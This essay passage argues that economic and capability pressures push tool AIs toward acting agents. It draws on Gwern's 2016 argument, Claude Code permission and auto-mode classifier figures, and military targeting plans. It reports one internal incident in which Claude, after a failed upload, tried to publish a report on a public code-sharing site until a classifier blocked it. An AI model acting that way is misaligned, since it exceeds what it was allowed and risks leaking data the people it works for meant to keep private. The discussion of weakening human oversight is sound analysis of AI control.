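Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, predicted this pressure in 2016. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs which only inform people will lose to AIs that act. One reason is economic, since a system that waits for a person is slower and less useful than one that doesn't. The other is that an agent can try things, learn from the results and get better at learning, so Gwern expects it to become more capable than a system limited to answering questions.

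*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering what the AI would advise. If someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they have, that plan may well be to let the AI carry out the work, because the AI is their most powerful resource. The user can refuse, but a rival who accepts will have the better plan.

One reply to Gwern is that a large predictor could do the difficult thinking while much simpler agents used its answers. Most of a modern AI's ability comes from learning to predict a huge fixed body of data, which doesn't require it to act. Bengio and colleagues rely on something like this division when they put the goals in the software around their predictor. The reply works better against Gwern's point about intelligence than against the economic one, because the simpler agents would still be faster if they didn't have to wait for people.

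Figures from Claude Code support the economic argument. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. Among business customers, users of the classifier produced about 25% more pull requests, though the keenest developers may have been the first to adopt it.

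In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. People could already choose not to be involved in each decision, but under the new default they have to change a setting to be involved in each one.

People still make some decisions, but earlier or later in the work. Users can approve a plan before the agent starts, and engineers at Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro review the finished code. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses the classifier for all of his own coding but goes back to checking each step when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him, where a mistake would affect other people.

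Reviewing finished work differs from receiving advice because the agent has already acted. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier blocked the attempt. Without the block, an engineer who looked at the results the next morning would have been too late to stop the leak. In an advice-only system, a person has to decide before the first action, which is when waiting has the greatest drawbacks.

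Armies have the same reason to hurry. Albergotti found no sign that the US military or Palantir wants to take people out of targeting entirely, but people who know Palantir's plans say the company expects language models to suggest strategies in future and perhaps to make some targeting decisions themselves. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that after Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Anthropic, too, responded to careless human approval by adding a machine check. Both changes may well prevent mistakes, which would make it harder to argue for giving people more time to decide.
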